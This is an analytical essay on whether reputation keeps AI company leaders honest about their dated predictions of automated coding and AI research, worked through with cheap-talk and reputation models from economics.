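# Reputation and AI leaders' dated predictions of research automation

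## The predictions, and why their authors might be believed

Since 2025 the leaders of several artificial intelligence companies have publicly predicted that AI will write most computer code or do the work of an AI researcher, and many of them gave a date. A dated prediction is a public statement that something will happen by a named date or within a named period. Unlike most talk about the future, it can be checked by anyone once the date passes. If speakers lose trust or money when they turn out to be wrong, people outside the companies have some reason to believe the next date. If they don't, the dates are closer to advertising.

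One view is that the prospect of losing trust keeps the speakers honest, and another is that it mostly does not. A third is that punishing missed predictions is the wrong aim, because it teaches people to stop making forecasts that anyone can check.

Research automation matters more than most subjects of corporate forecasting because a system that can do AI research can help build its own successor, creating a possible feedback loop. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with Meta's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that millions of copies of an automated engineer might repeat in weeks or months the progress Meta made between its first Llama model and its fourth. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling", but answered that chips, buildings, permits and power would still take time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go further in *Built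 for broad benefit* (2026), where they expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

### The dates

The best known of these predictions comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. He made it in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. That month Anthropic also published a summary of its advice to the White House that included a date for what it calls "powerful AI". Zuckerberg gave investors one date on an earnings call in January 2025 and gave Patel another in April. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the January date. OpenAI presented its timetable on 28 October 2025 in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*.

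| Speaker | Made in | What would happen | How the speaker put it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | an AI agent with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" | no qualifier quoted | end of 2025 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | "I think" | June to September 2025 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | "we may be" | March 2026 |
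| Anthropic | March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge" | "we expect" | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2025 | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | "I would guess" | April to October 2026 |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | "quite capable AI research interns" | "making plans around" | September 2026 |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" | "we look towards" | March 2028 |

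Zuckerberg's April prediction is much narrower than Amodei's, because "these efforts" refers to Meta's own work on Llama. Anthropic's prediction is the widest, with automated AI research as one of many consequences. Its powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface a person uses for digital work, reason through tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and control laboratory equipment.

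### Why outsiders listen

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they cannot see the company's unreleased models, its training runs in progress or how much of its research its models already do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its intern goal "according to our measurements" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own* (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could check the work.

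Amodei acknowledged to the Council that the insiders' advantage has limits, because you don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. But a company's leaders still see more than anyone else does, and their listeners have to act before the predicted date.

Investors have the most money at stake. On the livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure, at about $1.4 trillion over many years, and would need far more if Pachocki's research plan worked out. An investor who believes the March 2028 date may see those commitments as cheap, while one who expects the same milestone in the late 2030s sees bills falling due long before the revenue. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* noted that the timetable coincided with a corporate restructuring that gave OpenAI new ways to raise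 capital. The public now faces the same judgement about Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to the profile of Amodei that accompanies *The making of Anthropic*.

Governments use predicted dates to decide what is urgent. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked for tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. Its expected date for powerful AI is a large part of its case for acting quickly. After the US government published its AI plan, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. This overlap is weak evidence about the date, since officials could want more power stations for AI without believing in any particular year.

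Customers and recruits make smaller bets, but many of them. A firm choosing between hiring engineers and buying AI tools needs to estimate what the tools will do next year. A researcher choosing an employer wants to know which laboratory is ahead and how long the job will exist. In March 2025, students deciding whether to learn programming could read in Fore's article that the change Amodei predicted might eliminate thousands of software jobs, and a few paragraphs later that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the field to grow by 17 percent between 2023 and 2033.

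### What a single statement is worth

Economists model this situation as a game between a sender, who knows more and speaks, and a receiver, who listens and then acts. They call a statement cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it and the receiver cannot check it at the time.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show this with a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who thinks the two equally likely. The employer gains 1 by giving a high-ability worker a demanding job, 3 by giving a low-ability worker an undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also suffers from a mismatch, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If instead the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the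 claim. The employer will then give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one.

Put an AI company in Sally's place and an investor in the employer's. There are two possible states of the world: research automation arrives within two years, or it arrives later. Suppose the investor starts out giving "within two years" a probability of 30 percent, and the company wants the investment in both states. The company then says "soon" in both, and by Bayes' rule the investor's new probability is

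$$P(\text{soon} \mid \text{company says "soon"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3.$$

The investor has heard a confident statement from the best-informed party available and is exactly where they started. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general result: if the sender always wants the same action, every equilibrium is uninformative. (An equilibrium here is a pattern of speaking and believing that neither side can gain by abandoning alone.)

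Real interests overlap more than this. A company with $1.4 trillion of commitments does not want backers who expect automation next month and leave when it doesn't arrive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of partly shared interests. The sender knows some quantity *t* between 0 and 1, which could stand for how fast research automation is coming. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to *t*, but the sender wants the action to be *t + b*, where *b* is the sender's bias and both sides know it. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender never reports *t* exactly in equilibrium. At most, the receiver learns which of a limited number of intervals *t* lies in.

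The version with squared losses in the lecture notes of Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, is simple enough to work by hand. Let every value of *t* be equally likely, and let the sender have two messages, "slow" when *t* is below a cutoff *c* and "fast" when it is above. The receiver's best reply is the middle of the interval, so *c*/2 after "slow" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "fast". A sender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two replies, which means that its preferred action, *c + b*, lies halfway between them:

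$$c + b = \frac{1 + 2c}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The sender says "fast" 70 percent of the time, and the receiver then acts as if *t* were 0.65. The same arithmetic rules out a third message at that bias. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the message no longer carries any information about *t*.

If this is roughly the right picture of an AI company talking to investors, the month in "September 2026" is false precision. A biased sender who speaks once may be able to convey whether something will happen soon, but a listener should not infer much more than that.

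People seem to be more honest than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the model predicts, but consistently revealed more than the theory allows. It is hard to know how far this applies to chief executives, because no laboratory offers its subjects stakes as high as OpenAI's.

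### What repetition adds

*Cheap Talk*, an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, lists ways for a receiver to learn more from a biased expert, including longer exchanges, consulting other experts and contracts. Other experts are easy to find in this case. In the same week as Amodei's prediction, Fore reports, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the share of code that AI could write at 20 to 30 percent. But Krishna also runs a technology company, so a receiver has to consider his interests too.

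A dated prediction is cheap talk only until its deadline, after which receivers can compare it with the outcome and adjust how much they believe the sender's next one. In the models, reputation is the probability receivers assign to the sender being honest, which they revise after each such comparison. In the simplest models, a sender is either honest and always reports truthfully, or opportunistic and reports truthfully only when it is in their interest.

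Suppose the investor from earlier, who starts at 30 percent, hears "soon" from a company with a reputation of 0.5. An honest company says "soon" only when it is true, while an opportunistic one says it regardless, so the investor's estimate rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. With a reputation of 0.9, it would rise to 81 percent. A good reputation is therefore worth money to a company that wants to persuade people, and a company that exaggerates puts that money at risk.

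Whether the risk deters anyone depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff is worth to the sender today. Suppose exaggeration gains the sender 10 now but loses trust that would have been worth 15 next period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lost trust is worth 13.5 today, so the sender does better by being honest. At 0.5, it is worth only 7.5, so the sender exaggerates. A company that expects the next funding round to decide the race is closer to the second case.

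The AI case is more complicated because Sally knows her own ability, whereas Amodei and Pachocki can only make better-informed guesses about the future, and honest guesses miss too. Suppose an honest forecaster in this field misses 40 percent of deadlines and an opportunist misses 70 percent. If observers start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a forecaster is honest, one miss lowers that to 36 percent, which is damaging but not ruinous. It takes several misses to tell the two types apart, and that takes years when each deadline is a year or more away.

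Amodei talked as if he expected to be held to his words. He was 70 or 80 percent confident in a broader forecast that within about two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any remote work that people do. He said that if progress stopped, he could see "people spend the next ten years laughing at me".

### Forecasts and goals

To judge whether a speaker was wrong, we need to know whether they were forecasting what would happen or stating a goal for their own organisation. A forecaster who gives events an 80 percent chance and is wrong most of the time has bad judgement or is acting in bad faith. A research director may sensibly set goals with an even chance of failure, because ambitious targets get more out of the team. The director will then miss about half of them without having misled anyone who understood the odds.

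Amodei's 90 percent figure is plainly a forecast, but it lacks a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether a prediction came true. He said "the code" without saying whose code or how to count it. Fore's article changed this to "all the code produced" and dropped the "I think". Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, later graded the forecast false "in the relevant sense", remarking that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

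Zuckerberg's April statement is harder to classify. He phrased it as a forecast ("I would guess"), but he had just told Patel that Meta was building a coding agent and a research agent to do that work. Meta can help make such a guess come true by deciding to use its own tools.

Anthropic has stated its prediction with varying confidence. In the web summary, it writes "we expect" powerful AI and gives a window that ends in early 2027. In the formal submission, it writes that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is compatible with almost any later date. But in the introduction to the same submission, it writes without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. If powerful AI has not been built by the spring of 2027, a critic could accurately quote the summary to show that Anthropic was wrong, and a defender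 could accurately quote the submission in reply.

OpenAI mixed goals and forecasts the most. Pachocki introduced his dates as "internal goals" but warned that the company might be quite wrong about them, a warning that suits a forecast better than a goal. He then said OpenAI believed the intern was "actually quite close". Altman called both milestones "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." Press coverage left out much of this caution. The Information described a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI "expects", and TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* also opened with what the company "expects".

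By June 2026 the content of the prediction had also changed. Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated AI researcher as a goal, but they now believed that by March 2028 AI systems working in tandem with human researchers may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. That is much less than the "fully automated AI researcher" of the livestream. OpenAI also has some freedom over which version it will have to meet. TechRadar quotes Altman, answering a question about artificial general intelligence, as saying that the goal for March 2028 is to have a true automated researcher "and define what that means".

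## The view that reputation keeps forecasters honest

People who expect reputation to discipline AI companies can argue that exaggerating usually doesn't benefit a company, because one that needs money and staff next year also needs people to believe it next year. This argument works even if Altman and Amodei aren't unusually truthful and any of these companies would exaggerate if it benefited from doing so. Economists have built several versions of the argument since the 1980s, which differ in the conditions under which reputation keeps companies honest.

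### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, describes a receiver who must rely on a sender without knowing the sender's motives. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Claiming to be a friend doesn't make a sender credible, since an enemy would claim the same, so credibility comes only from a record of accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend, as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) point out in *Reputation Pays*, and such partnerships last until one party exploits the other's trust.

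A two-round game with invented numbers illustrates the logic. The sender is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver starts out 80 percent sure that the sender is a friend. In each round the true state is 0 or 1, with equal odds. The sender knows the state and sends a report, and the receiver then picks a number, trying to get as close to the truth as possible. The receiver loses the round's stake multiplied by the square of the error, and learns the true state at the end of the round.

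An enemy lies in the second and last round because it has no further use for the receiver's trust. If the truth is 0 and the receiver hears "1" and is still 80 percent sure of it, the receiver picks 0.8 and the enemy gains 0.8², or 64 percent of the stake. If the enemy already lied in round one, the receiver ignores the report and picks 0.5, so the enemy gains only 25 percent. Keeping the receiver's trust by not lying in round one is therefore worth 39 percent of the second stake to an enemy.

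Now go back to round one, and suppose the receiver expects even enemies to tell the truth for the time being. The receiver takes the report at face value, so a lie would gain the enemy the whole of the first stake, $x_1$, at the price of trust in round two, where the stake is $x_2$. The enemy tells the truth if

$$0.39\,x_2 \ge x_1,$$

which means that the second stake must be at least 2.6 times the first. If the second stake is less than 0.8 times the first, the enemy lies immediately. Between those two ratios the enemy lies some of the time.

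An enemy who is pretending to be a friend is as useful to the receiver as a real friend. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls this the discipline effect of reputation, as distinct from the sorting effect, by which the receiver learns who is who. Strengthening one effect can weaken the other. If every enemy tells the truth in round one, the receiver is as unsure afterwards as before, at 80 percent. A clean record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when a lot of money is at stake.

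A longer case, which Salonen and Wiberg adapt from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, shows how much a receiver can gain from discipline alone. A board fills the same post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more effective candidate is worth 1 when following the policy the board likes and 0 otherwise, and the board sees only a one-in-three chance that this candidate shares its taste. For a single appointment, the board would choose the safe candidate. With five, it can choose the effective one and get its preferred policy for three terms whatever the candidate's taste, because a candidate who doesn't share the board's taste gives up 1 per term by following its policy and gains 2 from holding the post. That candidate follows the board's policy half the time in the fourth term and not at all in the fifth. The board can expect about 4.2 in total, against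 2.5 from five safe appointments.

In both examples the sender stays honest because enough is still at stake later. OpenAI is arguably in that position, since its $1.4 trillion of commitments stretch over many years and it has yet to raise most of the money. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar pattern in a game where the uncertainty is about the listener's motives. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the parties start with small stakes and increase them over time. With a larger conflict, the stakes start smaller and grow faster. But if future stakes keep the sender honest, that discipline weakens as the largest stake approaches, so investors have most reason to doubt the timetable that comes with the biggest request for money.

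### A later report that tests the statement

In Sobel's model, the receiver has to think that the sender might be a friend. *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) does not need that condition. It models a self-interested manager who privately learns something about the business that an investor cannot verify, and who decides what to say about it. If the two meet only once, no communication takes place. If they keep meeting, the manager almost always tells the truth, provided that the manager is patient, a later accounting report is useful for judging whether the earlier statement was true, and the investor assesses the manager's statements over a long enough period.

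Suppose a manager says that customers are keen on a new product. No auditor could confirm this when the manager says it, but a year later the accounts show what customers bought. They don't show what the manager believed when making the claim, and an honest manager may have been unlucky. This is why the length of the assessment matters so much.

Take the forecasters from earlier, with honest ones missing 40 percent of deadlines and opportunists 70 percent. Suppose an investor writes off anyone who misses more than half of their predictions:

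| Predictions assessed | Misses that lead to a write-off | Honest forecasters written off | Opportunists who escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 or more | 32% | 16% |
| 20 | 11 or more | 13% | 5% |

An investor who judges forecasters on one prediction each will do little better than chance. Twenty predictions make a fairly good test if each miss is independent of the others. Misses about AI may not be independent, since one wrong assumption about the speed of progress could make many predictions wrong.

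The investor also might not carry out the threat. The usual punishment in repeated games of this kind is to stop listening to anyone who has lied once. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this to a parent threatening never again to believe a child who fibs. Carrying out the threat hurts both sides, so after a lie they would both rather start afresh, and a sender who foresees this has less to fear from lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if the two sides can renegotiate like this, the receiver can never get close to the best outcome the threat would otherwise secure.

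Some honesty survives, but the receiver has to give up some advantage to get it. In one arrangement, the sender tells the truth and the receiver does not use it entirely to their own advantage. In another, the sender exaggerates, and the receiver recognizes this but acts as if the claim were true. An investor who knows that a company's timetable is optimistic, but funds the company anyway to stay on good terms with it, fits the second arrangement quite well.

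This objection is stronger against Stocken's argument than against Sobel's. In Sobel's game, a receiver who catches a lie stops listening because the lie reveals that the sender is an enemy, and that remains true even when both sides want to start afresh.

### Keeping one's word about a goal

Stocken's manager reports on an existing fact, whereas Pachocki's intern and automated researcher were goals. Receivers of a goal want to know whether the company will do what it said. The investment bank First Boston made a well-known promise of this sort about bonuses in the early 1990s, and when it broke the promise, key staff left for its rival Merrill Lynch. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) start from that case in *A Reputation for Honesty* and ask what a speaker gains by keeping their word.

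In their model, a patient firm faces a sequence of customers, each of whom deals with it only once. At the start of each period, the firm privately learns its costs and which actions it can take. It announces what it intends to do, and then the firm and the customer act simultaneously. The customer knows the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period. An honest firm chooses the announcements that serve its interests but always carries them out. An opportunistic firm has the same payoffs and patience but can break its word.

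Their main example is a firm that makes a product of high or low quality for a customer who either trusts it or doesn't. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, when it is cheap to make | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| High quality, when it is expensive to make | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low quality | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

When high quality is cheap, the firm would like to commit to providing it and earn 1. When high quality is expensive, the firm does better to admit that it will provide low quality, which keeps the customer away and earns the firm 0. If high quality is cheap three-quarters of the time and customers believe the firm in both situations, it averages 0.75. A firm that builds a reputation for always providing high quality may average only 0.5, because it has to provide it even when doing so is expensive.

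A research laboratory's circumstances change too often for it to promise constant success. One attraction of honesty is that, if people trust the laboratory's word, it can tell them "not this year" and still be believed when it says "yes" the year after.

The 0.75 is the firm's Stackelberg payoff, the most it could expect if it could commit to an action each period before the customer chose. Theorem 1 guarantees a sufficiently patient firm, honest or opportunistic, almost that payoff in every equilibrium. This requires that later customers have some evidence of whether the firm kept its word, and that customers be slightly unsure what the firm is able to do. The firm can nearly always choose freely, but each action has a small chance of being the only one available. If that chance is 1 percent each for high and low quality, the guaranteed payoff in the example is 0.725.

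The proof depends on how customers react when a firm they doubted keeps its word. A customer who doubts an announcement must think the firm is quite likely to break its word. If the firm keeps it, later customers raise their estimate that the firm is honest. Suppose they start at 10 percent and expect an opportunist to keep its word half the time. Each kept promise then doubles the odds of honesty, and after six the estimate is 88 percent. A firm that always keeps its word can therefore face only a limited number of doubtful customers, and a patient firm can wait them out.

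By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that firms that can always choose any action can get stuck in equilibria with low payoffs. In the example, every firm might announce low quality, provide it and earn 0 forever. Customers believe that only an opportunist would announce high quality, so an honest firm that could provide it cheaply has no reason to announce it, and nobody sees evidence against the belief. The small chance that only high quality is available rules out this equilibrium, because honest firms must then sometimes announce high quality.

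Morris finds a similar problem for an adviser who has exactly the same interests as the receiver. If biased advisers tend to say "1", then saying "1" lowers an honest adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be true. An adviser who cares enough about future influence will avoid saying it, and the receiver loses the information. The equivalent in AI is a laboratory that expects automated research within two years but publishes a later date to avoid sounding like a salesman.

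Fudenberg and his co-authors also extend Theorem 1 to firms that make their announcements before knowing what will be feasible. This case is closer to a research goal, since even an honest firm must break its word when the announced action proves impossible. The result still holds if every action is almost always feasible and firms of both types occasionally make each possible announcement. A contractor who is occasionally too ill to work meets the first requirement, but a laboratory that announces an automated researcher two and a half years ahead does not. Altman described OpenAI's milestones only as plausible. When a goal has roughly even odds of being impossible, observers learn little about the company's honesty if it misses the goal, and the theorem no longer applies.

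A company that reputation has made credible may still not be completely honest. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) studies a patient sender who advises a sequence of receivers with access to the full record. Only the sender knows how much it hurts them to lie. If receivers think lying might hurt the sender almost as much as a successful lie would help, the sender can do nearly as well as if they could sign a binding contract about what to say in each situation.

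But such a sender would like to sign a contract that permits some lying. Suppose the investor who gives "within two years" a 30 percent probability stands to gain as much from a right investment as to lose from a wrong one. The sender's ideal policy is then to say "soon" whenever it is true and in three-sevenths of the cases where it is false. The investor finds "soon" correct exactly half the time, which is just often enough to act on. So reputation can hold exaggeration to a rate that receivers will tolerate and still not eliminate it.

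### Raising money with optimistic statements

The model in *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers* (Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch, 2016) is the version of the argument that comes closest to the situation of AI companies and their backers. In it, a manager needs outside money for a new project in every period. A good project always succeeds, while a bad one succeeds only with probability $p_b$ and loses money on average. The manager knows which kind it is and can make an optimistic statement about it. Investors stay for one period, so those who lose money can't punish the manager later, but new investors can see how earlier statements turned out.

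An honest manager makes the statement only about good projects. An opportunistic manager gains immediately by promoting a bad one, but if the project fails, investors know that the manager lied and the manager's reputation falls to zero. From then on, the manager's optimistic statements raise no money. The manager can finance good projects only through cautious investors who do their own research and recognise a good project with probability $\rho$.

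Let $\alpha$ be the share of projects that are good, $d$ the discount factor and $l$ the share of profit that a statement costs in legal and other expenses. Gropp and colleagues prove that even an opportunistic manager can be truthful in equilibrium if and only if

$$\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} \le \alpha\,\frac{d}{1-d}\left(1-\frac{\rho}{1-l}\right).$$

The left side of the inequality is the odds of getting away with a lie. The right side grows with the manager's patience and with the number of good projects for which the manager will need investors' trust. If the inequality is strict, truthfulness is the only equilibrium of the type studied.

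For example, suppose the discount factor $d$ is 0.9, 30 percent of projects are good, and statements cost 5 percent of profit. If cautious investors recognise one good project in five, the manager stays truthful as long as the chance of a lie going undiscovered is at most 68 percent. If they recognise four in five, the limit drops to 30 percent, because the manager could get most good projects funded without being trusted. Impatience lowers the limit even more. With one in five recognised and $d$ at 0.5, it is 19 percent.

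Secrecy supports honesty in this model because outsiders who can't see for themselves have to rely on the manager's word, which makes that word valuable. By this reasoning, AI laboratories have valuable reputations to protect. But the model also assumes that everyone sees whether a project succeeded and that failure proves dishonesty. Predictions about AI research don't fit either assumption very well, because the same secrecy makes a laboratory's missed predictions hard to detect, and an honest laboratory can still be wrong.

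To test the theory, Gropp and colleagues used 23,833 observations from annual reports that US companies filed between 1993 and 2009. They measured the share of each report made up of words such as "aim", "intend" and "target", which appear in the "Goal" and "Try" lists of a standard dictionary for text analysis. The share averaged 0.19 percent for companies without a credit rating, which the researchers treat as opaque, and 0.16 percent for companies with one.

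Among the unrated companies, the more profitable ones used more of these words, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. An extra ten percentage points of profitability was associated with an increase of at most 3 percent in the average count. Companies with more debt due in the coming year also used more of them, but this link disappeared when comparing different years of the same company. Among rated companies the links were weaker, and debt made no detectable difference.

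The results fit the theory, but they are not evidence that managers told the truth. Gropp and colleagues counted how much managers said about the future but did not check whether they were right, and a company with debts to refinance has reason to sound hopeful whether or not it is honest. They cite a more useful British study from 2003, in which Hussainey and colleagues found that companies' statements about future profits helped to predict changes in their earnings. Such statements evidently contain some information, but fear of losing investors' trust may not be the reason.

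The largest change in the data is a decline between 2000 and 2008, when the average fell from about 0.26 to 0.10 percent for unrated companies and from about 0.22 to 0.10 percent for rated ones. Gropp and colleagues suggest that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on financial disclosure, may have made companies more transparent and so left managers with less to gain from talking about the future. The act can't be the whole explanation, because the decline started in 2001. But if Gropp and colleagues are even partly right, making companies easier to check may also lead them to offer fewer predictions.

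### How much trust has to be at stake

The trade-off in all these models is simple enough to put in one line. Suppose that exaggerating a date gains a company $G$ once. With probability $q$, receivers later recognise the miss, and from year $T$ onwards the loss of trust costs the company $V$ a year. The present value of that loss is $V(d^T + d^{T+1} + \dots)$, so honesty pays if

$$G \le qV\,\frac{d^{T}}{1-d}.$$

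With a discount factor of 0.9 and a loss that begins after one year, the right side is 9*V* if receivers are certain to recognise the miss. The company would have to gain more than nine years' worth of trust from a single exaggeration to make it worthwhile. If receivers have a one-in-five chance of recognising the miss, the bound falls to 1.8*V*.

Delaying the loss by a few years weakens the deterrent only modestly. If the loss begins after three years instead of one, the bound falls from 9*V* to 7.3*V*. It would take an extra delay of about 15 years to weaken the deterrent as much as cutting $q$ from 1 to 0.2 does. Whether anyone will be able to tell that a prediction was wrong therefore matters more than how far away its date is.

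The formula is too optimistic in assuming that an honest company is never punished. At the miss rates assumed above, exaggerating raises the chance of a miss by only 30 percentage points. Even if receivers recognise and punish every miss, the bound is 2.7*V* rather than 9*V*. If they recognise only one miss in five, it falls to 0.54*V*, and an exaggeration that gains a company the equivalent of seven months of trust is profitable.

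When a listed company misses an earnings forecast, the fall in its share price gives some idea of what the lost trust costs. Nobody has a comparable figure for a missed date for automated research, so any estimate of *V* is largely guesswork. *V* could be large if people who doubt a company's dates also come to doubt its other statements, such as those about the safety of its models.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

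AI companies come closer to meeting Stocken's condition of patience than the other two. OpenAI has made commitments it can pay for only if backers keep believing in it for years, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. Amodei's remark about people laughing at him for ten years suggests that he, at least, thinks about his long-term reputation.

But an AI company that believes its own predictions has an unusual reason to be impatient. If it expects automated research by 2028 to decide which company leads the industry, trust in 2030 may matter little to it. If it sees a 20 percent chance each year that events will make its present reputation irrelevant, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the bound on a profitable exaggeration falls from 9*V* to 2.6*V*, even if receivers recognise every miss.

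AI leaders' predictions least satisfy the condition that a later report tests the statement. A company's accounts can show whether customers are paying for coding tools, but not what share of all code AI writes. OpenAI used its own measurements to assess its automated intern. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI is somewhat easier to test, because it lists abilities that outsiders could check once the company released such a system. Someone would still have to decide which of Anthropic's differently worded deadlines to apply.

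The record is also short. The seven predictions listed earlier come from three companies, two or three from each, and only five of the deadlines had passed by December 2026. Companies could lengthen the record quickly by publishing more predictions about smaller matters, such as their next model's score on a named test. Ten a year from each company would give investors twenty to judge it by in two years, whereas reaching twenty at the present rate of two or three every two years would take until about 2040.

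## The view that exaggeration can go on unpunished

Sceptics can accept that trust is valuable to AI companies and still doubt that exaggeration loses them much of it. A missed date may not convince anyone that the speaker was dishonest. Even people who are convinced may prefer to keep dealing with the speaker as before, and a speaker who expects trust to stop mattering soon may not care about losing it.

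### Errors that expose nobody

In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes an enemy because the sender always knows the truth. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to senders whose information is unreliable. The sender is a financial journalist who is either compulsively honest or willing to mislead the market in order to trade against it. When a tip turns out to be wrong, readers can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

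Suppose the journalist's private information is right 60 percent of the time. An honest journalist passes it on and is right equally often. The worst possible liar always reports the opposite, and is still right 40 percent of the time because the information itself was wrong that often. If readers start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the journalist is honest, one wrong tip lowers this to

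$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.4,$$

and three wrong tips in a row lower it to about 23 percent. The result depends heavily on how often honest people are wrong:

| Honest sender is right | Worst liar is right | Trust after one miss | Trust after three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

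If honest forecasters never missed, one miss would end all trust, as it does in Sobel's model. Forecasts of research automation probably belong near the top of the table. An AI company has no reason to report the opposite of what its researchers believe. But a company that names early dates regardless of its researchers' beliefs could easily end up with a 40 percent record, because early dates sometimes come true. It would be harder to catch than the opportunists in the earlier examples, who missed 70 percent of their deadlines.

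By December 2026, no more than two deadlines had passed for any of the leaders whose predictions begin this report. At these rates, observers' trust in a leader who missed both would still be 31 percent, down from 50. After three predictions, 35 percent of opportunists would have more hits than misses and would be trusted more than when they started, while 35 percent of honest forecasters would be trusted less.

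An opportunist would do better by sometimes telling the truth than by always lying. If readers think a source is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, and they expect opportunists always to lie, then a tip is as likely to be wrong as right and they ignore it. An opportunist must therefore tell the truth some of the time to have any influence, and doing so also slows detection. One who is right half the time keeps 34 percent of readers' trust after three straight misses.

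Opportunists do lose their reputation for honesty in the very long run. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that observers who see only noisy signs of a player's actions almost surely learn the player's type eventually, and notes that this also happens in Benabou and Laroque's model. If an opportunist behaved exactly like an honest sender, nothing that happened could change the opportunist's reputation, so the opportunist would have no reason to keep behaving well. Opportunists must therefore cheat at least occasionally, and the cheating leaves statistical traces that build up.

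Missed predictions reduce trust slowly. If an honest leader's predictions come true 60 percent of the time and the worst liar's 40 percent, each miss multiplies the odds of honesty by two-thirds and each hit multiplies them by one and a half, so a hit cancels a miss. Trust falls from 50 percent to below 10 percent only when misses outnumber hits by six. For the worst liar, that takes 30 predictions on average, or about 24 years at the rate these companies have been making them. Cripps and his co-authors also think that realistic models of lasting reputations need a way to renew uncertainty about a player's type. In an AI company, a new chief executive or head of research could renew that uncertainty long before 24 years had passed.

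Benabou and Laroque argued that when truthfulness is hard to verify, regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders. The equivalent for AI would be to limit when executives can sell shares after making a prediction, which would reduce the gain from exaggerating rather than increase the penalty for a missed prediction.

### Honesty to a degree

An exaggerator can go unpunished even without noise. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a sender who knows the truth and whose every lie is revealed at the end of the period. The sender can still exaggerate because receivers expect even a respectable sender to do so sometimes.

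Their game fits the investor who gives "within two years" a 30 percent probability. The investor wants to invest only if automation is coming soon, while the company always wants the money. A respectable company says "soon" whenever it is true and in a fixed share, say 20 percent, of the cases when it is false. The investor tolerates this because "soon" needs to be right only half the time to be worth acting on. An opportunistic company chooses how often to lie, knowing that each lie makes it look less like the respectable one.

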